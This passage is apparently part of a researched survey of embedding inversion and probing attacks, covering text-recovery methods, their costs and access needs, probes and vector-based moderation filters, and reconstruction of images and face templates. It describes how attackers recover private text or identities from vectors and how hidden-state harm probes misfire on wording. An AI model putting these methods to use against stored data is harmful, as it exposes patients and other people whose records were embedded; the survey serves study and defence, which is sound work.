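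For the same reason, the table does not show that OpenAI's embedder leaks more than Mistral's. Vec2Text may suit OpenAI's embedder better. Longer vectors also aren't reliably easier to invert. GTR-base returns 768 numbers and Mistral's embedder returns 1,024, but paraphrased prompts reconstructed from GTR-base embeddings scored higher on BLEU, 24.4 against 13.8.

### How much comes from the vector and how much from guesswork

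An inverter contains a language model, which is trained to predict what people tend to write. If a text begins "What are the symptoms of", the model might produce most of those words with little information from the embedding. A high score could then overstate how much the embedding reveals.

To rule this out, researchers can run the same language model without the vector, or with another text's vector, and see how well it does. Elaasar and Lopes did neither, and acknowledge that their results do not separate the two sources. The problem is most serious for the health prompts, because their phrasing is repetitive. However, the model would rarely name the right disease from habit alone, so it must have used the vector for some of those exact matches, though how many is unknown.

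Their study also uses a single training run for each embedder and gives no confidence intervals. With 800 texts per category, sampling error alone would put a margin of roughly three percentage points on either side of the 24.5%. The gap between health and general prompts is much too large to be explained by sampling error, but the gap between general prompts and their paraphrases is only a little larger than sampling error might produce. Another training run could shift any of the numbers by an unknown amount.

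In studies that do make the comparison, the vector accounts for most of the recovered text. In Xiao's experiments, a language model without the vector got 2.1% of tokens right. Morris and colleagues started Vec2Text from random tokens instead of a sensible initial guess. After 20 rounds it had reproduced 50.0% of Wikipedia passages exactly, nearly as many as the 51.6% from its usual starting point. The language model's knowledge of English could still have helped with the corrections, but it could hardly have determined which of millions of possible passages to write.

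*Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) describes a finer-grained version of the test. The researchers hid certain words in a sentence and measured how likely an inversion model was to produce them with and without the sentence's embedding. Only the increase in probability counts as information from the embedding. Running this test on the health prompts would show how much of the 47.4% comes from OpenAI's vectors.

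## What access recovery requires

Vec2Text needed millions of texts paired with their embeddings, and repeated queries to the embedder, to recover most of its test sentences. A thief who copies a vector database gets neither, so inversion may not work outside the laboratory. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an inversion method, calls the need for so many pairs "a prohibitive assumption". Since 2024, several teams have tested what an attacker can recover with a few pairs, with queries but no pairs, and with vectors alone.

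### Many pairs and query access

Anyone with an account can collect text-vector pairs for a commercial embedder by sending public texts to OpenAI or Mistral and saving the vectors that come back. Elaasar and Lopes trained their inverters this way, using a collection of about 8.8 million short web passages. Their attacker only has to take the target vector from the victim.

Training took between one and three days per embedder on five GPUs, the processors that run most machine learning.

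| Embedder | Hours on five GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 160 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 62 | 308 |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 61 | 305 |

The total of about 773 GPU-hours is an estimate from elapsed time, which may include time spent waiting for the vendors' servers. If renting a GPU cost $1 an hour, the computing for the inverter for OpenAI's embedder would cost about $308, plus OpenAI's fees for embedding the texts. An attacker would pay this once and could then use the inverter on any number of vectors from that embedder.

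The corrections still take a few more queries for each of those vectors. Xiao's inverter, which was trained on two million texts, avoids those queries, but it recovered few texts exactly.

The laboratory objection is stronger for an embedder that outsiders cannot query, such as one a company trained for its own use. An attacker would then need leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, or a method that works without them.

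### A few leaked pairs

A company might leak some of its documents together with their vectors, and many more vectors without the documents. In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who has such a leak but cannot query the embedder. Their method uses the leaked pairs to train a stand-in that imitates the embedder, then uses the stand-in to help train an inverter, which reconstructs text from vectors.

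Studies of this kind mostly report ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 100 for how much wording two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. *Embedding Inference Attack* reports that the stand-in method, tested on vectors from OpenAI's older embedder, scored 22 on one collection and 13 on a collection of news articles. Li and colleagues' earlier method scored 14 and 6.

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, need fewer pairs because their inverter only has to handle vectors from their own embedder. They trained it on 150,000 public texts, which took three hours on one GPU. They then used the leaked pairs to find a linear conversion from the target embedder's vectors to their own, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. The same inverter works for every target embedder once they find the conversion for it.

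The test used 200 web texts. With 1,000 pairs, ROUGE-L was 41 for both OpenAI embedders tested. The inverter scored 54 on vectors from its own embedder, which need no conversion, so the converted vectors reached about three quarters of that score. With 30 pairs, the score was above 20.

A single pair reveals very little. The attack scored about 10 with one pair, compared with 7 for random vectors, although Chen and colleagues emphasize that one pair is enough for a "partially successful" attack.

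Even with 1,000 pairs, the method recovers the gist and scattered phrases more than exact text, although a few sentences came out almost word for word. In reconstructions from OpenAI's older embedder, the F1 score for recovering names and figures was 53 for products and 34 for organizations, but only 14 for dates and 0 for times of day. An inverter trained on English turned a French description of an organic compound containing only carbon into "a chemical compound composed of carbon", which conveys the subject but gets the detail slightly wrong.

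The results also depend on the texts used. On passages from web searches, ROUGE-L for OpenAI's older embedder was 24 instead of 41, and it fell to 19 when the inverter was trained on a different kind of text. When Kim and colleagues drew the 1,000 pairs from unrelated material, ALGEN scored only 14 to 16 on such passages, and the stand-in method scored 5 to 6. A small leak is therefore most useful to an attacker if the leaked texts resemble the ones still hidden.

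### Query access without pairs

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method for recovering text from embeddings without training an inverter. A general-purpose language model drafts a text and repeatedly rewrites it, while software compares each version's vector with the target vector and keeps the closest versions.

On web passages from MS MARCO, the method reached F1 scores of 50 to 60, meaning it recovered many of the right words, though not necessarily in the right order. On Enron emails, between 82% and 92% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original email. Zhang and colleagues describe what they recover as "key semantic information", a more modest aim than recovering the exact wording, as Vec2Text tries to do.

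Kim and colleagues build the text one word at a time. A language model proposes many continuations, and the software sends only the most promising ones to the target embedder. It uses the returned embeddings to estimate how the other continuations would score, which reduces the number of queries.

They tested this on 200 web passages from MS MARCO and 200 biomedical texts. ROUGE-L was about 25 to 26 for OpenAI's two current embedders and 17 to 23 for the two open embedders. For three of the four embedders, scores were lower on the biomedical texts than on the web passages, but by less than three points.

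One of the original texts describes BACnet as a communication protocol used mainly in building automation and the heating and ventilation industry. The reconstruction includes BACnet's name and purpose, but also a claim that is not in the original, that it is the most widely used protocol in the building industry. An attacker with only the reconstruction could not tell which statement the language model had added.

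The abstract of *Zero2Text* reports a BLEU score 6.4 times that of earlier methods. The comparison is with a version of Vec2Text trained on 1,000 pairs of unrelated text instead of millions, so it shows which method works better with little data, but not that Zero2Text recovers more than a fully trained Vec2Text.

### Finding out which embedder to query

An attacker who relies on queries has to know which embedder produced the vector. Companies sometimes disclose this. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte show that an attacker can also identify the embedder from the documents a search system returns, even if users never see a vector.

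The attacker has a copy of the document collection and a list of embedders the system might be using. The attacker asks a question, notes which documents come back, and rules out each embedder on the list that would have picked different ones.

The researchers tested 13 open embedders on about 7,400 MS MARCO documents, with one machine-written question per document. Of the 7,433 questions, 1,249 could each identify the right embedder on their own when the system returned three documents, and 4,547 could when it returned five. An attacker who asked questions at random usually needed only a few. The method also distinguished three embedders in AnythingLLM, an application for building chatbots on one's own documents.

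The attack fails if the documents are private or the embedder is not on the attacker's list. The researchers did not test any commercial embedders. The attack also recovers no text by itself, but it removes one obstacle for someone who has a vector or expects to get one.

Operators can make identification harder by discarding documents that match a question poorly. A strict cutoff reduced the number of revealing questions from 1,249 to 194. It barely affected search with some embedders but made search with another almost useless.

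### Vectors alone

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has only a collection of vectors. The attacker does not know which embedder produced them, cannot query it, and knows only something general about the originals, such as that they were English text. The paper's software, vec2vec, translates the vectors into those of a different embedder that the attacker can use freely.

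This relies on a conjecture that different models represent the world in similar ways. In the toy example with the cat, the kitten and the bank, another embedder would return different numbers but would probably still put the cat near the kitten and both far from the bank. If two embedders arrange a million texts in similar patterns, software might be able to line up the patterns without access to any of the texts, much as a person could align two unlabeled maps of the same islands.

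In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a general form of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models represent data in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version for models with the same training objective and type of data. They conjecture that such models' representations become similar enough for software to learn to translate between them without matched examples.

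Vec2vec is trained to translate vectors so that a second network cannot distinguish them from real ones. Translating a vector there and back must return the original, and vectors that were similar before translation must stay similar afterwards.

Jha and colleagues trained the translator on vectors from two embedders, using a different set of a million passages for each. In the main test, translated vectors for text embedders were closer to the correct vector than to any of 8,191 others 82% to 100% of the time. On patient records, the figure was between 1% and 60% for embedders built on different underlying models.

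To see whether the translations revealed anything, the researchers compared each one with the embeddings of possible labels and picked the closest. The table shows the share of texts with at least one correct guess, across 14 pairings of embedders built on different underlying models. The last column shows the best case, in which the same embedder produces the vectors for both the texts and the labels.

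| Task | Translated vectors | Untranslated vectors | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a tweet, one guess from 19 | 24–37% | 4–22% | 24–34% |
| Disease in a patient record, ten guesses from 2,673 | 9–36% | 3–20% | 76–100% |

For tweets, translation lost almost nothing, but at best only about a third of the topic guesses were right. Jha and colleagues do not compare this with always guessing the most common topic. For patient records, translation lost most of the information, and in two of the 14 pairings it was no better than leaving the vectors untranslated. When the embedders had the same type of underlying model, untranslated vectors gave better disease guesses than translated ones in all six pairings, so the attacker would not have needed vec2vec.

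The researchers also ran Zhang and colleagues' inversion method on translated vectors of 50 Enron emails and 50 tweets. They used a language model to judge whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. By this measure, up to 80% of the emails and 67% of the tweets leaked, depending on the embedders. The test is lenient because recovering the right subject counts as much as recovering a name or a figure. In one example, an email to someone named John about trades on a particular date became a sentence about future transactions and "John G", which would tell an attacker roughly what the email was about but not what it said.

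Real attackers would probably do worse, for three reasons:

- **Matching material.** Both sets of training vectors came from the same collection of Wikipedia-based questions and answers. A thief with a hospital's database would have only vectors of patient records to learn from, and would have to guess what kind of text to compare them with. Jha and colleagues did not test this.
- **Number of vectors.** With 50,000 vectors from the unknown embedder, the translator still found the right match 81% of the time, compared with 92% for a million. With 10,000, it did so only 1% of the time.
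- **Unreliable training.** For unrelated embedders, only 3 of 15 training runs succeeded. The researchers could identify the successful runs because they had the original texts, which an attacker would not.

Later methods may overcome some of these limits. *mini-vec2vec* (2025), a follow-up, attempts the same translation with simpler, linear transformations.

### Whether different models really converge

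Researchers disagree about how far the Platonic hypothesis holds. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but notes that there is no consensus on what models converge to.

The main challenge comes from Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity measures rise with model size for statistical reasons, even without real convergence. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), when they corrected for this by comparing each score with what chance would produce, the trend toward greater overall similarity largely disappeared. Larger models still agreed more about which items are each other's nearest neighbors, but not about how far apart those neighbors are.

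Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend. Models process data in many layers, and the correction applied to the highest similarity found across them. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

Another objection is that some of the similarity between models must come from shared architecture, not from learning about the same world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models resembled one another more than trained ones did, scoring 0.86 versus 0.61 on a common measure.

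Jha and colleagues still achieved their translations, and it makes no difference to an attacker whether two embedders are similar because they model the same reality or because their developers built them alike. The dispute matters more for untested embedders, since vec2vec depends on the overall arrangement of vectors and not just on which vectors are neighbors. Results with CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, already suggest limits. When CLIP was one of the two embedders, the translator found the right match between 0% and 72% of the time.

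### Whether recovery always needs the embedder or leaked pairs

In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte compare the assumptions behind six inversion methods: Vec2Text, Li and colleagues' method, the stand-in method, ALGEN, Zhang and colleagues' method and Zero2Text. They conclude that all attacks need either access to the embedder or leaked pairs. This is true of those six methods but not of inversion in general, because Jha and colleagues, whom the paper does not cite, describe an attacker with no access to the original embedder and no pairs.

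The conflict is smaller if "reconstruction" means recovering a text's wording, because vec2vec has so far recovered only gist, attributes and occasional names. The table also wrongly lists ALGEN as needing only leaked vectors. Chen and colleagues also need the vectors' texts to work out the conversion.

### What the attacks cost at scale

Methods that train an inverter need more computation at the start but less per vector. Zhang and colleagues' method needs no training, but it takes 30 to 90 seconds per vector on one GPU, so a million vectors would take one to three years. Zero2Text embeds an average of 2,180 candidate texts per vector. After about 900 vectors, it would have embedded more texts than the two million Xiao used for training, though many of Zero2Text's candidates are only a few words long. Jha and colleagues usually needed one to seven days on one GPU to train each translator,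 and an attacker would still have to run an inversion method on its output.

These costs would not deter someone who wanted to read a few valuable records. They would matter to an attacker who wanted a whole database, unless the attacker trained an inverter. Training one for a commercial embedder may cost only a few hundred dollars in computing.

The laboratory objection is therefore weak for vectors from commercial or openly available embedders, because a thief can query these embedders as easily as the owner can. It is much stronger for private embedders, where the attacker needs either leaked pairs of texts and vectors or many vectors, and recovers less. All these studies used research collections that the researchers had embedded themselves, and none attacked a company's database.

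| What the attacker has besides the vector | Studies | Wording recovered | Gist, names and attributes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millions of pairs and query access | Morris and colleagues; Elaasar and Lopes | 6% to 92% of short texts exactly | 89% of full names in shortened patient notes |
| Up to 1,000 pairs | Chen and colleagues | Phrases, and a few sentences almost exactly | Gist, some product and organization names, few dates |
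| Query access | Zhang and colleagues; Kim and colleagues | Many of the words and some short phrases | Gist, and something about 82% to 92% of emails |
| Only more vectors from the same unknown embedder | Jha and colleagues | Occasional words | Something about up to 80% of emails; a correct disease among ten guesses for 9% to 36% of patient records (unrelated embedders) |

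## Whether sensitive or harmful content can be detected in a vector

Inversion often recovers more than an attacker needs. A thief who wants to know which patients in a stolen database have diabetes only needs to answer one yes-or-no question about each vector, without reconstructing the patients' notes. Software that answers such questions could also help a platform flag vectors that encode threats or weapon instructions. If it worked, it would undercut Cloudflare's reason for exempting vectors from its output filter, that the numbers are meaningless for moderation.

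### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier. Its developer collects texts with known labels, such as "mentions an animal" and "does not", embeds them, and uses a standard statistical procedure to find the weights that best separate the two groups. The developer then tests the probe on other labeled vectors. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector v by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

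s = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose that training on the toy embedder's vectors gave weights of 1 and 4 and a constant of −1 for "mentions an animal".

| Sentence | Vector | Score s | Probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 + 2.4 − 1 = 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Kitten | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 + 3.2 − 1 = 2.8 | 0.94 |
| Bank | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 − 2.4 − 1 = −2.6 | 0.07 |

The probe classifies all three correctly without access to the words. A linear probe for the smaller of OpenAI's current embedders would have 1,536 weights instead of two. Some probes are small neural networks, which can detect combinations of numbers that a weighted sum misses.

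### What probes reveal about people

In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) trace research on this kind of leak back to Coavoux and colleagues, who inferred demographic information from embeddings in 2018, and Pan and colleagues, who recovered keywords in 2020.

In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested the hidden states of a language model that summarizes hospital records. Hidden states are the numbers inside a model at one layer while it processes a text. The researchers made one vector by averaging the hidden states of all the tokens in the prompt, much as many embedders do, and took another from the last token alone. The table shows how often linear probes predicted what the hospital had recorded about the patient.

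| Recorded attribute | Chance | Average of all tokens | Last token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (two categories) | 50% | 99.7% | 76.9% |
| Race (five categories) | 20% | about 32% | about 23% |

The prompts left out the hospital's demographic fields, but the notes could contain clues such as "he" and "she", which may explain the nearly perfect score for gender. The score for race may be low because the records contain few clues to it, not because the vector hides it well. When Liu and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on human-written summaries of the same hospital stays, it reached only 33%. The gap between the two columns also means that an operator who tested only the last-token vector would badly underestimate what the average reveals.

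Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, probed the fixed-size block of numbers that some newer language models use to store the conversation so far. They fed in synthetic comments by 300 invented authors and predicted each author's age with an average error of 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 for a baseline that ignored the comments. The probes also predicted sex, relationship status and education. These traits may be harder to predict for real people.

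In another experiment, Fu and colleagues gave a model a private fact with four possible values. A probe using a random 0.15% of the stored numbers identified the right value 69% of the time in one run and 83% in another, compared with 25% for guessing. Each run tested only 32 people, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Platforms do not normally return hidden states to customers, but Tsai and colleagues found similar leaks in the output of GTR-base, the open embedder that Vec2Text inverted well. They ran Vec2Text on embedded notes from critical-care patients and counted only the sensitive words it recovered. It recovered 88% of the words for a patient's sex, 83% for symptoms and 70% for diseases.

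Detecting sensitive keywords in a vector may not require reconstructing the full text. Tsai and colleagues tested a small classifier that predicts only which words are present. On a collection of general sentences, it identified 53% of the sensitive words, compared with 60% for Vec2Text, which reconstructs the full text.

Membership inference is about the embedder's training data, not the customer's text. In *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether CLIP had learned from a named person's photograph, and whether CLAP, a similar model for sound, had learned from a named person's voice. The only personal data their method needs is the name, but it requires enough access to the model to compute how small changes to an input would alter its vector, so a customer who receives only vectors could not use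 it. They designed it for regulators and outside auditors who have a copy of the model.

### Classifiers that moderate text by its vector

Singapore's government already moderates text using vectors. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that converts each text to a vector with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, then classifies it with a small neural network that receives only the vector. The network was trained on about 26,000 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums.

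The table compares this filter with four commercial ones by F1 score, which accounts for both missed unsafe texts and false alarms. Singlish is Singapore's everyday mix of English with Chinese, Malay and other languages.

| Filter | Singlish | Tamil | English (BeaverTails) | English (OpenAI's test set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 73.7 | 70.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 | 65.4 | 77.1 |
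| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | Not supported | 76.4 | 77.4 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 70.6 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 | 51.3 | 74.8 |

LionGuard 2 had the advantage of training on Singaporean text, so its lead on Singlish does not show that vectors are better than text for moderation. The English results are more informative. Using only vectors, the filter did about as well as commercial products that read the text. Cloudflare's reason for the exemption therefore does not hold for vectors in general, though it does hold for the text filters that platforms currently run.

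An earlier version used a linear probe on vectors from BGE Large, an open embedder. *LionGuard* (2024) reports that this probe scored 0.819, compared with 0.675 for OpenAI's moderation service. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system catches more unsafe text with fewer false alarms.

Other filters use a chat model's hidden states, which the model computes anyway. *Legilimens* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), an early example, classified 82% to 95% of prompts correctly on four collections. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) extends the approach to images and audio. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) describes a small classifier that flags harmful posts using CLIP vectors of their images and text.

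False alarms can be rare. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) presents HERALD, a detector that tracks hidden states from layer to layer. Across seven collections of harmless prompts, it wrongly flagged an average of 1.1% to 1.4% of prompts, depending on the chat model. However, those collections include programming tasks and school mathematics, which are easy to distinguish from requests for help with a crime.

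### Whether probes recognize harm or only its usual wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes on hidden states learn how harmful requests are typically worded rather than what makes them harmful. They trained probes on one collection of harmless prompts and one of harmful prompts. The probes correctly classified at least 98.8% of other prompts from the same collections, but detected between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two harmful collections they had not been trained on.

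To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced only the harmful part of each request, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When the researchers reworded the requests, false alarms fell to between 0% and 17%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

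These failures may come partly from narrow training data. On HarmBench, a collection that neither study's probes were trained on, Wang and colleagues' probes caught at most 31% of harmful prompts, while Wu and colleagues' probes caught 59% to 91%. The two studies used different chat models and training prompts, so the reason for the gap is unclear. HarmBench also contains only harmful prompts, so a probe that flagged every prompt with an alarming word would do well on it.

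Wang and colleagues did not test embedders, but LionGuard 2 also depended heavily on its training data. The same network had an average F1 of 45.3 when Tan and colleagues trained it only on public English collections, and 80.3 when they trained it only on Singaporean comments.

Intent is probably harder to detect than topic. A novelist's description of a poisoning and a poisoner's plan share most of their vocabulary and may have similar vectors. The CLIP classifier's developers acknowledge that it classifies statistically and does not reason explicitly about intent or context. Text filters also misjudge intent, but they can examine the exact wording.

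### Why a probe may leak more than it can filter

If a probe can detect that a vector represents a threat or a diagnosis, anyone with both the probe and the vector can learn that fact without the text. A platform could use the same probe as an output filter, but the kinds of error that are acceptable differ between the two uses.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate probe to detect threats. It missed 15.8% of them and wrongly flagged 2.2% of other texts. Suppose that a platform returns a million vectors and that one text in every thousand is a threat:

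- The probe catches about 842 of the 1,000 threats.
- It also flags about 22,000 of the 999,000 other texts.
- Only about one flag in 27 is correct.

A platform that blocked every vector the probe flagged would turn away 26 harmless requests for each threat it stopped. The same result would be much more useful to a thief looking for threats in a million stolen vectors, because the probe would narrow the search to about 23,000 vectors and keep most of the threats. A probe can therefore be accurate enough to harm privacy but too inaccurate to block requests automatically. A platform that also had the text could still use the probe to select vectors for further checks.

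### What a filter for vectors would need

A probe works only with the embedder that produced its training vectors. Suppose another embedder returned the toy vectors with their two numbers swapped. Search would work as before, because all the cosine similarities would stay the same. But the bank sentence would become (−0.6, 0.8), and the probe would give it a score of 1.6, or an 83% chance of mentioning an animal.

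Detectors in real products are also tied to a particular embedding model. AISIX is a gateway that blocks requests whose embeddings are too similar to those of forbidden examples. According to its documentation, a similarity score "means something only against the embedding model that produced it". Some embedders also suit moderation better than others. When Tan and colleagues trained the LionGuard 2 network on vectors from five other embedders, its F1 score on Singlish fell from 88.1 to between 44.6 and 64.2.

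This is a modest burden for a company that runs one embedder. Tan and colleagues can retrain their network in under two minutes, although they would first have to re-embed the training texts. The operator of a gateway that passes on vectors from many vendors would need a probe for each embedder, and would have to notice whenever a vendor changed its embedder.

Labeling training data is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Tan and colleagues had three language models label their training texts, after checking which models agreed best with six human annotators. Wu and colleagues trained probes on only 100 labeled examples and reached 87% to 97% accuracy, depending on the chat model. That test was probably easy, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, which the probes may have learned to tell apart.

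A short harmful passage in a long document may be the hardest case. Suppose an embedder averages one vector per token. A linear probe's score for the document is then the average of its scores for the tokens. If the harmful passage makes up 1% of the tokens and each of its tokens scores 5, while the rest score −1, the document scores 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.94, which gives a probability of 28%. The harmful passage on its own would score 5, which gives a probability above 99%.

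In real embedders, each token's vector also depends on the tokens around it, so the passage might have more influence than this. The moderation studies mostly used short prompts and comments, so they provide little evidence either way. Averaging may help a probe detect properties that leave traces throughout a text. Liu and colleagues suggest this is one reason the averaged vector revealed more about race than the last token did. Splitting a document into short passages and embedding each one would make a single harmful paragraph easier to find.

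No company is publicly known to run such a filter on the vectors that an embedding endpoint returns. LionGuard 2 and AISIX come closest, but they compute vectors themselves from texts they want to judge. A provider could be running a filter without documenting it, but it would have little reason to, because it receives the text with every request and checking the text avoids most of these problems. A vector database host that receives only vectors would have more use for a probe.

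## What image embeddings reveal

Most text embedders return one vector per passage. Some image embedders likewise return one vector for the whole picture, while others divide it into a grid of small squares, called patches, and return a vector for each. Some search systems for scanned documents store patch vectors, and many chatbots that accept pictures use them internally.

The vectors for a picture's patches can together take up more space than the picture itself. In *TrustCLIP*, Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. Their version of CLIP turns a picture into 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers, one for each patch in a 16-by-16 grid and one for the whole picture. At 32 bits per number, these vectors take up 8.4 million bits, about seven times as many as an uncompressed picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A single vector would take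 up less than 3% as many bits as the picture. Patch vectors also preserve the layout, since each belongs to a known place in the grid.

One wrong name in a text reconstructed from its embedding points to the wrong person, but a reconstructed image can be wrong in nearly every pixel and still show a bedroom with two adults and a child, which may be all the owner wanted to hide. Exact match is therefore of little use for images, and researchers have to decide whether to count the kind of scene, the words on a page, or the identity of a face as a disclosure.

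Work on inverting images is older than the text studies. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, adjusted the pixels of an image until a model's internal numbers for it matched the target. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to produce the image directly. Newer methods use image generators, which have learned from huge collections what pictures usually look like. These give much sharper results, but a generator also invents details missing from the vector, so it can draw a convincing face that belongs to nobody. To test whether a reconstruction is faithful, researchers can compare it with the original, with other pictures of the same person, or with what the generator draws without the vector.

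### CLIP features

Athanasiou and colleagues considered an attacker who intercepts CLIP's patch vectors, for instance as a phone sends them to a chatbot in the cloud. The attacker feeds them to a publicly available image generator, adapted to take CLIP's vectors instead of a written prompt. The researchers tested this on photographs of 397 kinds of scene, including bedrooms, hospital rooms and jail cells.

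The reconstructions were poor pixel by pixel, with a reported error equivalent to a typical pixel being off by about 21% of the full brightness range. But they scored 0.21 on DreamSim, a distance measure designed to follow human judgments of similarity, where 0 means identical images. The published examples keep the layout of rooms, the poses of people and cues to their apparent age, gender and skin tone.

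The main text of *TrustCLIP* also warns that such reconstructions can reveal who is in a picture, but the paper's own test on celebrity portraits does not support this. Face-detection software found a face in 70.2% of the reconstructions, but a face recognizer measured their similarity to the originals as only marginally above chance. The vectors apparently encoded that there was a face, and roughly what kind, and the generator filled in the rest with invented details.

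This comparison separates faithful faces from invented ones. The evidence for the scenes is weaker because the researchers did not report what the generator produced without any vectors, which would have shown how much of the resemblance comes from its training on typical bedrooms. They did compare each reconstruction with its original, and they kept the generator's random starting point the same so that it could not explain differences between protected and unprotected vectors.

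Their defense is a small network that alters the vectors before anyone else receives them. They trained it to keep the vectors useful for naming the scene while making the attacker's reconstruction as unlike the original as possible. For comparison, they added random noise that moved the vectors as far as the network did.

| Vectors | Scenes named correctly | DreamSim distance from the original |
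|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 83.4% | 0.21 |
| With random noise | 12.5% | 0.64 |
| With TrustCLIP | 82.8% | 0.80 |

The noise made the vectors useless for classification and still hid less than TrustCLIP, which lowered classification performance by 0.6 percentage points. Retraining the generator on protected vectors helped an attacker only a little.

The defense did much less against a different kind of attacker. When Athanasiou and colleagues replaced the generator with a simpler network that converts vectors straight into pixels, TrustCLIP raised the distance only from 0.36 to 0.45. By pixel error, this network's reconstructions from protected vectors were even slightly closer to the originals than the generator's from unprotected ones. Simple networks tend to produce blurry averages, which do well on pixel error, but a viewer might not learn much from them. Still, the result suggests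 that part of TrustCLIP's protection is specific to the kind of generator it was trained against. The researchers argue, correctly, that no attacker can recover information the protected vectors lack, but this argument does not establish how much information is missing.

Protected vectors still contain some personal information. A probe identified the hair color in celebrity portraits 91.4% of the time from the original vectors and 89.9% of the time from the protected ones. The researchers present this as a success because the vectors stay useful, but it also means that a defense against reconstruction may do almost nothing against probing.

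TrustCLIP's trade-off was worse in a chatbot that answers questions about pictures. The distance rose only from 0.32 to 0.39, and the chatbot got worse at counting objects and reading text in images. A stronger version raised the distance to 0.62 but lowered the chatbot's score on a broad test of its abilities from 33.8 to 27.8.

### Face recognition templates

A face recognizer has to preserve the information that CLIP mostly loses. It turns a photograph of a face into a vector, called a template, so that photographs of the same person get similar templates. Many systems store the template instead of the photograph, partly for legal reasons. In *LBFTI*, Shen, Gan and Xia (2026) cite Chinese rules that bar organizations from storing face photographs unless the law requires it or the person separately consents. The rules direct organizations to use distinguishing features instead.

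George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, ran the same four inversion methods on templates and on other image embeddings. Between 67% and 100% of the faces reconstructed from templates passed as the right person, depending on the method. For CLIP and three other general-purpose embedders, the rate was zero or in the low single digits. The researchers set the passing score at the point where a recognizer wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. A real identity check would be stricter, so the high rates may somewhat overstate how many reconstructions would pass one. The low rates are more convincing because few reconstructions passed even this lenient test, though several of the methods were designed for templates and might suit CLIP badly.

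The researchers work for Persona, an identity-verification company, and they note that many businesses want image embedders that do not count as face recognition. Their results leave some doubt about whether CLIP qualifies. After some training on photographs of other people, software that compared CLIP vectors recognized 16% to 20% of pairs showing the same celebrity, at a setting meant to accept about one in 10,000 pairs showing different people. Face recognizers recognized about 94%. A CLIP vector can therefore sometimes link two photographs of a person even if nobody can reconstruct the face from it. George and colleagues tried removing the part of each vector that varies most between people. They describe the remaining leakage as in the low single digits, but their results for CLIP on these photographs still show 10% to 15%.

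All of this assumes an attacker who knows which recognizer produced the template. In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested attackers without that knowledge by training one inverter on templates from five recognizers, then giving it templates from those five and seven additional ones. The test set had 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. A reconstruction counted as a match if it passed at a setting that wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000, so about 0.1% of faces should match by chance. The table omits CosFace, one of the seven additional recognizers, because the earlier methods cannot process its longer templates.

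| Method and source of the templates | Matches the same photograph | Matches other photographs of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier methods, on the recognizer they were trained for | 99% to over 99.9% | 63% to 98% |
| GMoE-FTI, on its five training recognizers | 88% to 99% | 41% to 57% |
| GMoE-FTI, on six other recognizers | 25% to 37% | 15% to 17% |
| Four earlier methods, on the same six recognizers | Under 0.2% | Under 1% |

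The last column better tests whether the reconstructed face resembles the person. A template also contains traces of the lighting, pose and expression in the original photograph, so a reconstruction can match that photograph without looking much like the person. If the same recognizer produced the template and judged the match, the scores would be too high, because the researchers trained the inverter to produce faces whose templates match the original.

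An attacker who knows the recognizer can usually produce a face that passes as the person, and an attacker who doesn't may succeed about one time in six. The one-in-six rate may not hold for a recognizer with an unusual design, because the researchers classify all seven unfamiliar recognizers in the same families as two of the training ones.

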